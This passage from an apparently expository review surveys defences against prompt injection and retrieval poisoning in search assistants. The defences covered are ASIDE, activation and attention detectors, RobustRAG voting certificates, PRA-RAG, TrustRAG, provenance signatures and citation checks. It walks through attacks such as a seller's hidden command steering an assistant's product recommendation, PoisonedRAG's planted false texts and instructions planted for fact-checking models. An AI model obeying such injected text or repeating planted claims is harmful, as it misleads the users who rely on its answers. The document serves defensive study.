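The same paper tested ASIDE on GPT-OSS-20B, and the model did poorly at ordinary work. It completed only 10% of AgentDojo tasks and almost none in three other agent benchmarks, because it failed to produce usable tool calls. It scored 52.1% on MMLU-Pro with five examples. Three of ASIDE's own developers took part in the comparison, so careless implementation by a rival is unlikely to explain these results. Shilov and colleagues suspect that retraining the whole model on short, single-turn exchanges made it behave in ways that don't suit longer prompts. If so, the training data may have caused more of the problem than the rotation did.

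### A separate reader for documents

A more thorough redesign would process documents in a separate network. An encoder would convert the retrieved pages into vectors. A second network would process the instructions and the question and generate the answer, using a separate attention step called cross-attention to draw on those vectors. No word from a web page would then enter the sequence that contains the instructions.

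The parts for such a system exist. Google's T5 has an encoder and a second network that writes the output, although its encoder normally reads instructions and documents together. Wu and colleagues mention a 2024 design in which a small encoder reads inputs in chunks, but it is meant for handling longer texts. Adapting that design for security would also fall in the middle grade, and it would take more retraining than a rotation or a set of gates because the network that writes the output must learn to use a new kind of input.

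How much security this adds depends on what can pass between the two networks. If the encoder can only report "A", "B" or "C", a command to open the user's mailbox can't get through, but a wrong answer still can, and the user gets nothing else from the page. If the encoder instead passes on 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, it can send about a million bits, enough for dozens of pages of plain text. A command could survive in those vectors and influence the second network much as the original words would have.

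### How far the experiments go

The largest model in these experiments is Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, and all four groups added their component to a pretrained model. Wu and colleagues list the small size of their models as a limitation. The experiments therefore show the effects of retrofitting open models, but not what would happen if a leading developer built the separation in from the start.

*ASIDE* points out that building the separation between instructions and data into a model from the start is difficult in practice, because the model learns most of what it knows from web text in which nobody has marked which is which. This is one reason *ASIDE* reuses the existing vectors in rotated form instead of learning a second set.

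### Reading an unchanged model's internal states

Some defences may be able to use the distinction that an ordinary model has already learned. They monitor the model's calculations without changing the model, so they belong to the lowest grade of novelty. The operator needs access to those calculations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, compared the internal vectors that Llama 3.1 8B produces for instructions and for factual text. The two groups were much easier to separate in the version trained to follow instructions than in the version without that training. Their detector, AEGIS, looks for the direction that best separates the groups,

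w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average vectors for instructions and for factual text, and Σ describes how instructions vary among themselves. The formula gives less weight to features that change with the wording of an instruction. A passage that lies far enough along w counts as suspicious at that layer, and several layers then vote.

Voting keeps false alarms down. If each of L layers wrongly flags a harmless passage with probability at most β, and the detector requires a share q of the votes, then

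P(false alarm) ≤ exp(−2L(q − β)²).

With 20 layers, β at 10% and a simple majority, the limit is about 0.2%. But this assumes that the layers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they all process the same passage. Chen and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 1% on ordinary tasks. They also prove that small changes to the internal vectors can't push a harmless passage above the threshold. The proof doesn't cover the attacker's goal, which is to get a harmful passage below it. The eight kinds of attack in their main test used the standard settings of published code, so they weren't tailored to AEGIS.

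*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses the model's attention instead. As the model writes its response, the program measures how strongly each new token draws on each token of the retrieved text. A small classifier uses these measurements to predict which of the retrieved tokens belong to an injected command. If the program finds a long enough run of these tokens, it reports an attack, and it can delete them and keep the rest. On the seller's page, this would ideally remove the hidden line and leave the description of Filter B.

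Zhong and colleagues tested the method on five models and report that it did better than 15 other defences. They also report that it withstood adaptive attackers, including some with full access to the system. That is a stronger claim than Chen and colleagues' main test can support, but it comes from the method's developers.

### Somebody has to label the data

All these methods rely on something outside the model to specify which text is data. *ASIDE* assumes that the software can identify this text, as an email program can identify the text of an incoming message, and leaves the problem of inferring roles in a general chatbot to others. Shilov and colleagues make the same assumption and see it as an advantage, because the model doesn't have to determine which sources are trustworthy.

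For a search assistant, most of the labelling is easy because the user's question is an instruction and the retrieved pages are data. It is harder when the user pastes a web page into the chat window, because the software then receives the seller's hidden line as part of the user's message. The gates can treat part of a message as untrusted, but only if that part has already been identified. When Wu and colleagues mislabelled outside data with the user's role, resistance to a simple injection fell by 6 to 10 percentage points.

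Proposals differ on how far to trust the model's own writing. Shilov and colleagues normally treat it as trusted, Wu and colleagues give it a separate role, and Kariyappa and Suh put it at the lowest level of privilege. If an assistant copies the hidden line into its notes and later reads those notes as trusted text, the command is no longer marked as untrusted. Putting all of the model's writing at the lowest level avoids this, but may also make the model less likely to follow its own plan.

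Users also sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions in a document. A recipe is the easier case, because an assistant helping someone cook can treat a command like "Add two eggs" as information about the dish and act on the user's request. The rotation and the gates don't prevent this. A detector like AEGIS might have more trouble, since it looks for text that resembles an instruction, and the harmless examples used to develop it came from general question-and-answer collections.

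A form is harder to label. Suppose a user asks the assistant to complete an application form that requests proof of address and the password to the user's bank account. The assistant has to attach the proof of address but must not give the password, so a single label for the whole document gets one of the requests wrong. Shilov and colleagues reply that their method is for cases with a hard boundary between instructions and data, such as summarising a web page. For other cases they point to complementary methods, including the instruction hierarchy and contextual integrity, the test of whether a flow of information is appropriate to its setting. Those methods rely on the model's judgement of each request, which an attacker can try to mislead.

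### A document still has to influence the answer

The other objection is that closing every gate to untrusted text would block the laboratory's report on Filter A along with the seller's command. Shilov and colleagues reply that the model needs to block only the paths by which text becomes a command, while other heads still process the page's content. In their tests, the model lost little of its ordinary ability, which suggests this is at least partly possible.

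That reply doesn't cover the false article about Filter C, whose claim reaches the answer through the paths that have to stay open. ASIDE would rotate the words of the false article and the laboratory report in the same way, because both are data.

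## The view that comparing sources protects the answer

In the water filter example, eight of the ten retrieved passages are accurate and only one claims that Filter C removes lead. Someone who read all ten would probably side with the eight, even if they knew nothing about filters. Some researchers want assistants to use this redundancy. They accept that an attacker will get false text into a few passages, and they design the system so that a few passages can't determine the answer.

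Comparing sources works with existing models, so it belongs to the lowest grade of novelty. It covers both planted claims and hidden commands, because each corrupts only the passage it appears in. Some versions come with a robustness certificate that holds however cleverly the attacker writes. But every version needs enough clean passages to outweigh the poisoned ones.

### What a few planted texts can do

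Much of this work responds to an attack from early 2024, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker chose a question and a false answer to it, then added a few texts to the document collection. The retriever had to select each text for that question, and a model that read only that text had to give the false answer. The texts made false claims and contained no commands.

For each question, the researchers planted five texts in a collection of 2.7 to 8.8 million and let the system retrieve five passages. PaLM 2, a leading Google model of 2023, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO, two other standard question sets. These rates are less alarming given that the planted texts made up 89% to 100% of the retrieved passages, which left the model almost nothing else to read.

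Retrieving more passages weakened the attack, but with 50 passages, about a tenth of them planted, it still succeeded on 41% to 43% of HotpotQA questions. Deleting exact duplicates made no difference because the planted texts were all worded differently.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. An attacker may not need many planted texts to do this. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted one document per question and misled two open models from 2024, Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 43% to 81% of questions. They also cite an estimate that about 70% of retrieved passages don't directly contain the answer, so a planted text may compete with only one or two passages that do.

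Results for newer models are harder to interpret. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini only with their own defence switched on. Attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time, but this doesn't show how easily planted texts would mislead the model without the defence.

### Asking about one passage at a time

In an ordinary assistant, one bad passage can change how the model reads all the others, because they share a context. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a system that prevents this by having the model answer the question from each of ten retrieved passages in a separate context. It then combines the answers under a rule that limits how much any one of them can count.

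The seller's hidden line can still make the model recommend Filter B, but only in the run that includes the seller's page. The false article produces one answer recommending Filter C. The other eight runs contain neither page. Lewis and colleagues' 2020 system also processed passages separately, but it gave more weight to passages with higher retrieval scores, which an attacker can try to raise.

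For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG simply counts votes. Written answers are harder to count, because "Filter A" and "You should buy the certified one, Filter A" are the same vote in different words. Xiang and colleagues offer two solutions:

- **Keywords.** Software extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage. With ten answers and the settings for short questions, a keyword needs two appearances to survive. "Filter C" would appear once and drop out, but a second false article would bring it back.
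- **Next-token probabilities.** The model predicts the next token separately from each passage, and the software adds up the predictions. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one passage can change a token's total by at most 1.

### A certificate, worked through

Take a slightly harder case than the water filter. Of ten honest passages, seven support the right answer, one supports a wrong answer and two don't answer the question. An attacker may replace k′ of the passages with anything at all. The worst they can do is to replace passages that support the right answer and give all the new votes to the wrong one:

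| Passages replaced | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

The right answer keeps its lead as long as 7 − k′ > 1 + k′, which is true for one or two replacements. With three, the vote is tied and the guarantee no longer holds. In general, the lead before the attack must be greater than 2k′.

The calculation doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, because even the most persuasive passage gets only one vote. A certificate therefore differs from a low attack success rate, which a better attack can raise.

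In the main setting that Xiang and colleagues study, the attacker adds passages, which push out the lowest-ranked ones. This can help the defender. If the two passages that don't answer the question rank last, an attacker who adds three passages removes those two and only one vote for the right answer, which still wins by 6 to 4.

### How much RobustRAG can guarantee

Xiang and colleagues calculated certificates for 100 questions from each of several question sets, using Google Search to find ten passages per question. With one passage corrupted, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on questions with short written answers. This means that for about seven in ten multiple-choice questions, nothing an attacker could put in that passage would make the answer wrong. Certified accuracy fell as the attacker corrupted more passages, and was zero at five out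 of ten.

These are worst-case limits, and the system did better against actual attacks. Hidden commands and planted claims succeeded in 37% to 97% of short-answer tests without the defence, and in at most 15% with it. The tests used small models from 2023. The voting proof would also apply to a current model, and a model that reads each passage more accurately should have wider voting margins.

The certified accuracy describes a test set, however, and a user can't tell from it whether a particular answer is safe. To calculate it, the researchers needed the correct answer and a set of honest passages, and an operator has neither for a live question. The operator can look at the margin of the vote. If it is 8 to 1, for example, changing any three passages could not have changed the winner. The answer therefore didn't depend on a few passages, but it could still be wrong if most of the passages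 are wrong.

Reading passages separately also makes it harder to answer questions that depend on more than one page. One page may say that Filter A meets a certain standard, and another that the standard covers lead. Neither page alone shows whether the filter meets a standard for lead, so the model may answer "I don't know" for both. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work and suggest splitting them into simpler ones. Developers can also let the model read passages in small groups, but then one poisoned passage compromises its whole group. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as with ordinary retrieval, and biographies, which need several sentences, usually lost some quality.

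### PRA-RAG and the smallest ball

PRA-RAG tries to avoid asking the model about every passage. Tan and colleagues compare the passages' embeddings first and call the model only at the end. In its default setting, the system works as follows:

1. It retrieves eight passages and forms every possible set of three, which makes 56 sets.
2. It joins the three embedding vectors in each set into one longer vector, so that each set becomes a point in space.
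3. It looks for the smallest ball, centred on one of the points, that contains more than half of them. Distance here means the angle between two vectors.
4. It takes the set at the centre and averages its three vectors, with more weight for passages closer to the question. The model receives this average in place of the passages' text.

The idea is that sets of honest passages resemble one another and make up the majority, so the smallest ball should settle among them. For that, more than half of the sets must be free of poisoned passages. With K passages retrieved, n in each set and ε poisoned, the condition is

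C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For K = 8 and n = 3, C(8, 3) is 56, so at least 29 sets must be clean. One poisoned passage leaves C(7, 3) = 35 clean sets, which is enough. Two leave C(6, 3) = 20, which isn't. The default setting therefore covers one poisoned passage and would not cover the two in the water filter example.

Retrieving more passages helps a little. With 12 passages, the condition allows two poisoned ones, since 120 of the 220 possible sets of three are clean. But with sets of three, the condition always fails when more than about 21% of the passages are poisoned, however many the system retrieves. A simple vote can tolerate a larger share because each poisoned passage affects only one vote, rather than every set that includes it.

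### What the PRA-RAG bound means

Tan and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an attacker can move the result. Suppose a ball of radius R around the original result still contains most of the sets after the attack. A ball of radius at most R around the new result also contains most of them. Any two majorities of the sets share at least one member, so the two results can be at most 2R apart. The system finds the ball only approximately, and it reports a limit of three times an estimated radius.

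This limits how far a vector can move but doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and the reported limits are loose. Under attack, they average from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. At 90 degrees the cosine similarity is zero, so a larger limit allows the result to move to a text with nothing in common with the original. For Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on MS-MARCO under PoisonedRAG, the limit is about 109 degrees.

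The paper's assumptions are also inconsistent. The main text says that clean and poisoned passages don't have to be clearly separated in the embedding space, and that the certification holds even when they are very close. But an appendix assumes that every set containing a poisoned passage lies a certain distance outside the ball of clean sets, and adds that no method of this kind can guarantee a clean choice without such a separation. The two statements can both be partly right, because the limit on movement doesn't need the separation, but the claim that the system picks honest passages does. A false article that copies the laboratory report and changes only the name of the filter might lie very close to the original.

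In their abstract, Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate. The paper gives the setting as MS-MARCO with 20% of passages poisoned, which means one passage in eight after rounding down. No entry in its main results has both figures. The nearest are for Vicuna-7B, with 68% accuracy and 1% attack success under PoisonedRAG, and 71% and 0% under CorruptRAG, the single-text attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The difference is small and doesn't affect the overall result.

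The defence also worked in tests that its guarantee doesn't cover. With 20 passages, four of them poisoned, attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, although only 560 of the 1,140 possible sets of three passages contained no poisoned text. The low rates are therefore probably due more to how much the planted texts differed from honest ones than to the guarantee. Tan and colleagues generated the planted texts using published attacks with their default settings, and none of these attacks was designed to defeat PRA-RAG.

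### Filters that consult the model's memory

A developer can also compare the passages with what the model learned in training. Zhou and colleagues' TrustRAG system does this in its second stage. The first stage sorts the passages' embeddings into two clusters and looks for one that is suspiciously tight, because an attacker who writes several texts for one question tends to produce near-copies. In the second stage, the model writes down what it learned in training about the question, compares this with the remaining passages and discards those that conflict or don't help. It then chooses whether to answer from the documents or from its training.

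In tests with Mistral Nemo and one planted document, TrustRAG lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 68% to 13% on HotpotQA, from 51% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 43% to 12% on MS-MARCO. With TrustRAG's first stage alone, the rates were still 54%, 40% and 44%, because a single text can't form a cluster. Most of the reduction came from using the model's own knowledge. AstuteRAG, an earlier method that also uses this knowledge, lowered the rates to 24%, 10% and 16%.

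Tan and colleagues tested these methods alongside RobustRAG and PRA-RAG, with one of the eight passages poisoned. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, under the PoisonedRAG attack. Each entry gives the share of correct answers, then the attack success rate.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% / 46% | 33% / 18% | 17% / 48% |
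| RobustRAG | 66% / 9% | 66% / 12% | 56% / 24% |
| AstuteRAG | 47% / 5% | 48% / 5% | 35% / 9% |
| TrustRAG | 62% / 3% | 64% / 8% | 45% / 10% |
| PRA-RAG | 62% / 1% | 63% / 1% | 37% / 3% |

All four defences help a great deal. PRA-RAG lets the fewest attacks succeed, but RobustRAG is more accurate on all three question sets. With Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG is instead more accurate than RobustRAG on all three. I would not draw strong conclusions from small differences here.

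These tests favor relying on memory, because the model already knows most of the answers. Mistral Nemo answered 57% to 70% of Zhou and colleagues' questions correctly without any documents. But people use retrieval largely for what a model doesn't know, such as recent events. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B without retrieval could answer only 2% of the short-answer questions in RealtimeQA, a set about recent news. *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (2025) reports a test of a method that requires agreement with the model's own knowledge. The method did very well on two question sets, but its performance "deteriorates sharply" on a third, which apparently covers recent events.

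A filter like this can also reject true information. If Filter A lost its certification last month, an honest page reporting the change would conflict with the model's memory, just as a planted claim would. CorruptRAG exploits the opposite tendency, to accept updates that contradict the model's memory, by presenting the correct answer as out of date. Relying more on the model's memory therefore blocks more false claims but also more real updates. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) also checks passages against one another and against the question, but it still uses the model to check whether a document fits the model's existing knowledge.

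### Contradictions and search rank

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) returns to comparing the sources with one another, but also uses the order in which a search engine ranked them. Like RobustRAG, it first gets a separate answer from each passage. A second, smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, and if two groups are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked pages. Finally, the main model reads the remaining passages together, so it can write a longer answer than one assembled from keywords.

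In their example, two of five passages are corrupted. Passages 1, 2 and 3 agree with one another, but so do 1, 2 and 5. The system chooses the first group because passage 3 ranks above passage 5. Checking every possible group is feasible because these assistants retrieve few passages. Twenty passages form about a million groups, and for larger numbers the system takes samples.

If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, this would recover exactly the honest passages whenever they were in the majority. With an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of keeping a poisoned passage shrinks towards zero as the number of passages grows, provided that at most a fifth are corrupted and the checker's error rates are low enough. One requirement is that the probability of wrongly finding a contradiction between two honest answers is below μ/m, where m is the number of honest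 passages and μ is less than ½. That means below 6.25% with eight honest passages out of ten and below about 3.1% with 16 out of 20, so the requirement gets stricter as passages are added.

Their checker is correct about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores count every kind of mistake, so the rate of false contradictions is lower than 9%, but it's unclear whether the checker meets the requirement. The theorem also applies only when the number of passages is "large enough", which may be more than an assistant retrieves. Shen and colleagues therefore support it with experiments, and report that their method resists attacks better than earlier methods and remains highly accurate on clean pages.

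Comparing sources also relies on the poisoned answer contradicting the honest ones. It usually will when a question has one correct answer, such as the name of a chief executive, but it may not in the water filter example. "Filter A removes lead" and "Filter C removes lead" can both be true, and a page about Filter A may not mention Filter C, so the false article could join the largest consistent group.

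The preference for high-ranked pages relies on search companies' two decades of work against attempts to game their rankings. Shen and colleagues think this work makes the top places hard for an attacker to reach. Three of them also worked on RobustRAG, which took the more cautious position that a defence shouldn't rely on rank or timestamps because an attacker can manipulate them. Rank is also a rough substitute for judging who published a page, which would require someone to vet the sources.

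### Do honest pages outnumber the others?

Xiang and colleagues think that an attacker will rarely control more than a few of the top search results, which is reasonable for a popular question on which many established sites compete. But a few can be enough, because the attacker's passages only need to outnumber the honest ones that contain the answer.

Suppose that three of ten passages answer the question and the other seven don't, in line with the 70% estimate. If the attacker's pages displace only those seven, three planted pages tie the vote and four win it. Anyone can publish four pages, and some propaganda campaigns have published far more. In research collections, Zou and colleagues got nearly all of their five texts retrieved. Search engines are harder to manipulate, but a company's document store may have no comparable protection unless the company controls who can add to it.

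One response to manipulation is to retrieve more passages. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) mentions a comparison of 13 attacks and seven defences in which attacks were less effective on expanded document collections. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, certified accuracy rose as the number of passages went from 2 to 20, though the gains could be smaller after ten because lower-ranked pages add less information. Retrieving more helps when the additional pages are genuine and relevant, but an attacker who can publish 50 pages may supply the additional ones too.

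*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) tries to stop poisoned texts at the retriever, before any vote takes place. It proves that the defence is robust if a certain condition holds, but in one of its settings, no combination of the two main parameters between 3 and 15 meets that condition. The defence may still work there, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Even without an attacker, ten pages may not be ten independent sources. If each of seven pages has a 20% chance of being wrong on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least four are wrong is about 3.3%. If all seven copied the same press release, that chance is 20%, and the vote is 7 to 0 whether the release is right or wrong. A certificate doesn't detect this copying, because it counts how many passages an attacker may change and takes the rest as they are.

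Defences differ in how they treat close agreement between sources. PRA-RAG finds the tightest majority and treats it as reliable. *RAGSentinel* (2026) similarly treats outlying passages as poisoned, and its guarantee assumes an honest majority. TrustRAG and *GuardRAG* (2026) instead treat a tight cluster as a possible sign of coordination. Either approach can be right, depending on how many pages the attacker controls. If six news sites reprint a genuine laboratory result on Filter A, PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel will tend to accept it, while TrustRAG and GuardRAG may discard it. But PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel may also accept a false result on Filter C if six sites reprint it. *GuardRAG* acknowledges that closely related honest documents can look like coordinated poison, and that it has too little evidence to work with when only a few poisoned documents are retrieved.

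To tell these cases apart, a system would have to know whether the six sites had tested the filter themselves or copied one another. It couldn't determine this from how similar their text is, because two laboratories that independently reach the same result may describe it in much the same words, and an attacker can have a language model write one false claim in six different styles.

The attacker also chooses which question to target, and a seller has good reason to choose one that few pages discuss. Thousands of pages discuss whether vaccines are safe, but perhaps two discuss whether a particular model of Filter C removes lead, and the manufacturer may have written one of them. Xiang and colleagues don't try to protect answers to questions with too few honest passages, because they think even a person could not answer such questions accurately from the retrieved pages alone.

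## The view that sources and claims must be verified

A pharmacist who needs the maximum dose of a drug looks it up in a reference work whose editors they trust, rather than counting how many web pages agree on it. Some developers and researchers want assistants to work more like this, by limiting what the model may read and checking what it writes. An assistant might then answer safely even when hardly any honest pages discuss the question, a situation in which comparing sources fails.

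These methods work with existing models, so they belong to the lowest grade of novelty. But people who call a source or an answer "verified" may mean any of four things:

- The operator admitted the document to a closed collection, which outsiders can't add to.
- The document carries a signed record of who published it.
- A checker compared the claim with the cited passage and found that the passage supports it.
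- A database, a calculation or a proof confirms the answer.

### Closed collections

To build a closed collection, the operator chooses publishers, copies their documents into a protected store and restricts the retriever to that store. For the water filter question, the operator might include only documents from certifying laboratories and public health agencies. The false article about Filter C and the seller's page would then never reach the model, however cleverly they were written.

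OpenEvidence, an assistant for doctors, is built on this idea. According to a review titled *OpenEvidence*, the company says it started with free material from US health agencies and later licensed journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The tool rejects non-medical questions. *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* compared AI tools with expert writers in ophthalmology. OpenEvidence was the only tool whose citations were all accurate and complete, but none of the six tools matched the experts overall.

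Lawyers have used such tools for longer, with mixed results. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated (made invented or unsupported statements) on 17–33% of queries, although some of their makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations. The paper also gives a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models, but from a separate evaluation. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) offers a fairer comparison, with rates of 17–34% for Lexis AI and Westlaw AI and 43% for GPT-4, a smaller gap than the 58% figure suggests.

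Nobody had tampered with those collections, so these were ordinary errors. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) measured such errors in systems that could read only the text of a law. The study combined two retrievers with four language models and asked about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

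Small error rates add up in a long answer. The best system for the EU regulation used GPT-5 and made an average of 17.9 claims per answer, of which 1.5% were unsupported. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers (1 − 0.985^17.9) would contain at least one, compared with the measured 20%. The exact numbers should be treated with some caution because, for several systems, the paper reports more answers with contradicted claims than with unsupported claims of any kind, which is impossible under its definitions.

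Deliberate falsehoods can also enter a closed collection. In 2024, as Futurism recounts, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented a skin disease called "bixonimania" and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. Within weeks, ChatGPT and Gemini were describing the disease as real. Three researchers then cited the fake studies in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The paper was later retracted. A collection that excluded preprints but accepted peer-reviewed articles could have included that paper, and with it the invented disease.

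Operators may also want to include open reference works such as Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit. Volunteers correct many false edits quickly, but a copy of the page made before the correction will stay in the collection until the next update.

Stricter vetting leaves out more true material. If Filter A lost its certification last month and the operator updates the collection every quarter, the assistant will keep recommending it. Official sources can also be wrong for a time. In 2015, residents of Flint, Michigan, and outside researchers reported lead in the city's tap water while state officials still disputed it. An assistant restricted to official sources would probably have repeated the officials' position. An operator could include the outside researchers' work too, but would have to decide in advance which outsiders to trust.

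### Signed records of origin

A signature lets a reader check who published a document, even if the document didn't come from a trusted store. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology and media companies. As C2PA explains, the publisher's software writes a record of the content's origin and edits. The record includes a hash, a short code calculated from the content that changes if the content does. The software then signs the record with a private key. A reader's software uses the matching public key to check the signature, recalculates the hash and looks up the signer on a list of trusted signers.

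If someone copied the laboratory's report on Filter A and replaced "A" with "C", the hash would no longer match. However, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the check.

The larger limit is that, as C2PA acknowledges, provenance alone "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual". The website that published the false article about Filter C could give it a valid signature. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a valid record attributes an AI-generated picture to a human.

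Signatures are still useful to an operator who already knows whom to trust. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that they help recipients tell trusted sources from untrusted ones. An operator could accept anything signed by 40 named laboratories, wherever the assistant found it. The C2PA record can also list the material that went into a document. If six news sites listed the same press release, an assistant could count them as one source when comparing answers. But this only works if the sites record the release, which an attacker has no reason to do.

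Most documents on the web have no signed record of their origin. Signing is optional, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record. Plain text can't hold an embedded record, so C2PA advises storing it separately. When an assistant fetches an ordinary web page, the encrypted connection already identifies the site, so a signature adds most when somebody has copied or forwarded the document.

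### Checking claims against their sources

A support check examines the answer instead of the collection. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built one at the accounting firm PwC. Ordinary software splits a finished report into sentences, matches each with its citation and fetches the cited page. The checker then tests whether the link works and uses a language model to assess whether the page is about the right topic and whether it supports the claim.

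They ran the check on reports that 14 models wrote in response to 130 research questions. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

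A reader who clicks on a citation will therefore nearly always find a relevant page, but often not the fact they were looking for. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a separate audit of AI search engines and research agents, found similar rates, with citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. The PwC figures may somewhat understate citation accuracy, because the checker counted uncertain claims as unsupported and applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it.

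More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. This is a problem for methods that compare sources, because they become safer as the assistant reads more honest pages.

Part of the explanation may be that models don't cite in the way people assume. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a retrieval-augmented model. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

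All of these errors also occur without an attacker, and a support check is a good way to find them. Catching an attacker is harder. Suppose the assistant recommends Filter C and cites the false article for the claim that laboratory tests found it to remove lead. The link works, the page is about water filters, and the claim appears there almost word for word, so the check approves it. An honest answer about Filter A could be rated lower if the assistant shortened a cautious laboratory report to "Filter A removes lead" and the checker decided that the report didn't fully support that claim.

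The check does better against the seller's hidden command. If the assistant obeys it and writes that Filter B removes lead, the checker won't find that claim on the seller's page. The seller can get around this by adding the false claim to the page, but that would be openly false advertising, which a customer or regulator might notice.

The checker may also be a language model reading the same hostile page, so an attacker can hide instructions for it there too. *GPE* (2026), a benchmark for fact-checking models, includes planted evidence with instructions to disregard other sources. A developer can limit the harm by giving the checker no tools and restricting its replies to "supported" or "unsupported", but an attacker may still succeed by getting it to label a false claim "supported".

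A more thorough checker searches for independent evidence instead of stopping at the cited page. This could reveal that the claim about Filter C is unsupported, since no laboratory has published such a test. But the checker is then also a retrieval system that an attacker can mislead. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that plants evidence against fact-checking agents that split a claim into parts and verify each separately. The attack's success rates were 8.9% to 21.2% higher than those of earlier attacks.

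Some of the checking doesn't need a language model. If the assistant has to quote the sentence it relies on, ordinary software can confirm that the sentence appears on the page, and no hidden command can change the result. This rules out invented quotations, but a quotation from the false article would still pass because the article contains it.

### Confirmation by a database, a calculation or a proof

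For some questions, ordinary software can confirm the answer. Suppose the certifying body keeps a public register of filters. The assistant looks up all three filters and finds a certificate for lead under Filter A, one for taste under Filter B and none under Filter C. If the developer has programmed the assistant to recommend only filters with a certificate for lead, neither the false article nor the hidden command can get Filter B or C into the answer, even if both pages fool the language model.

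Verification guarantees only that the answer matches the register, which may be out of date. Filter C may remove lead even if it isn't listed, since its maker may never have applied for a certificate. The assistant could also look up the wrong product if it takes the model number from a poisoned page, and so find a genuine certificate for a different filter.

Checking calculations and proofs has similar limits. If an article reports that a filter reduced lead from 100 to 5 micrograms per litre and calls this a 99% reduction, a calculator will show that it is 95%. But an attacker can invent the measurements and still pass this check by getting the arithmetic right. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the conclusion may still be false if an attacker planted one of the premises.

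*Beyond the Document* (2026) mentions research on checking numerical claims against structured data, which suits statistics and prices. In law, a database can confirm that a cited case exists. Such checks are needed because AI hallucinations have come up in 2,203 court cases, 1,264 of them in 2026, according to a public count cited in *Commit or Abstain?*. California's State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

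Checking that a source exists is easier than checking that it supports a claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable, because the authority must also apply in the right jurisdiction and at the right date, and must support the point. Two lawyers who have read the same case may disagree about whether it supports the point. Many everyday questions, such as which filter is easiest to install, have no register to consult.

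### Relying on training instead of retrieval

A developer could switch retrieval off and have the model answer from what it learned in training. The seller of Filter B could then no longer change the model's answers overnight by editing a page. But the model would miss everything published since its training ended, and much of what it learned came from the same web.

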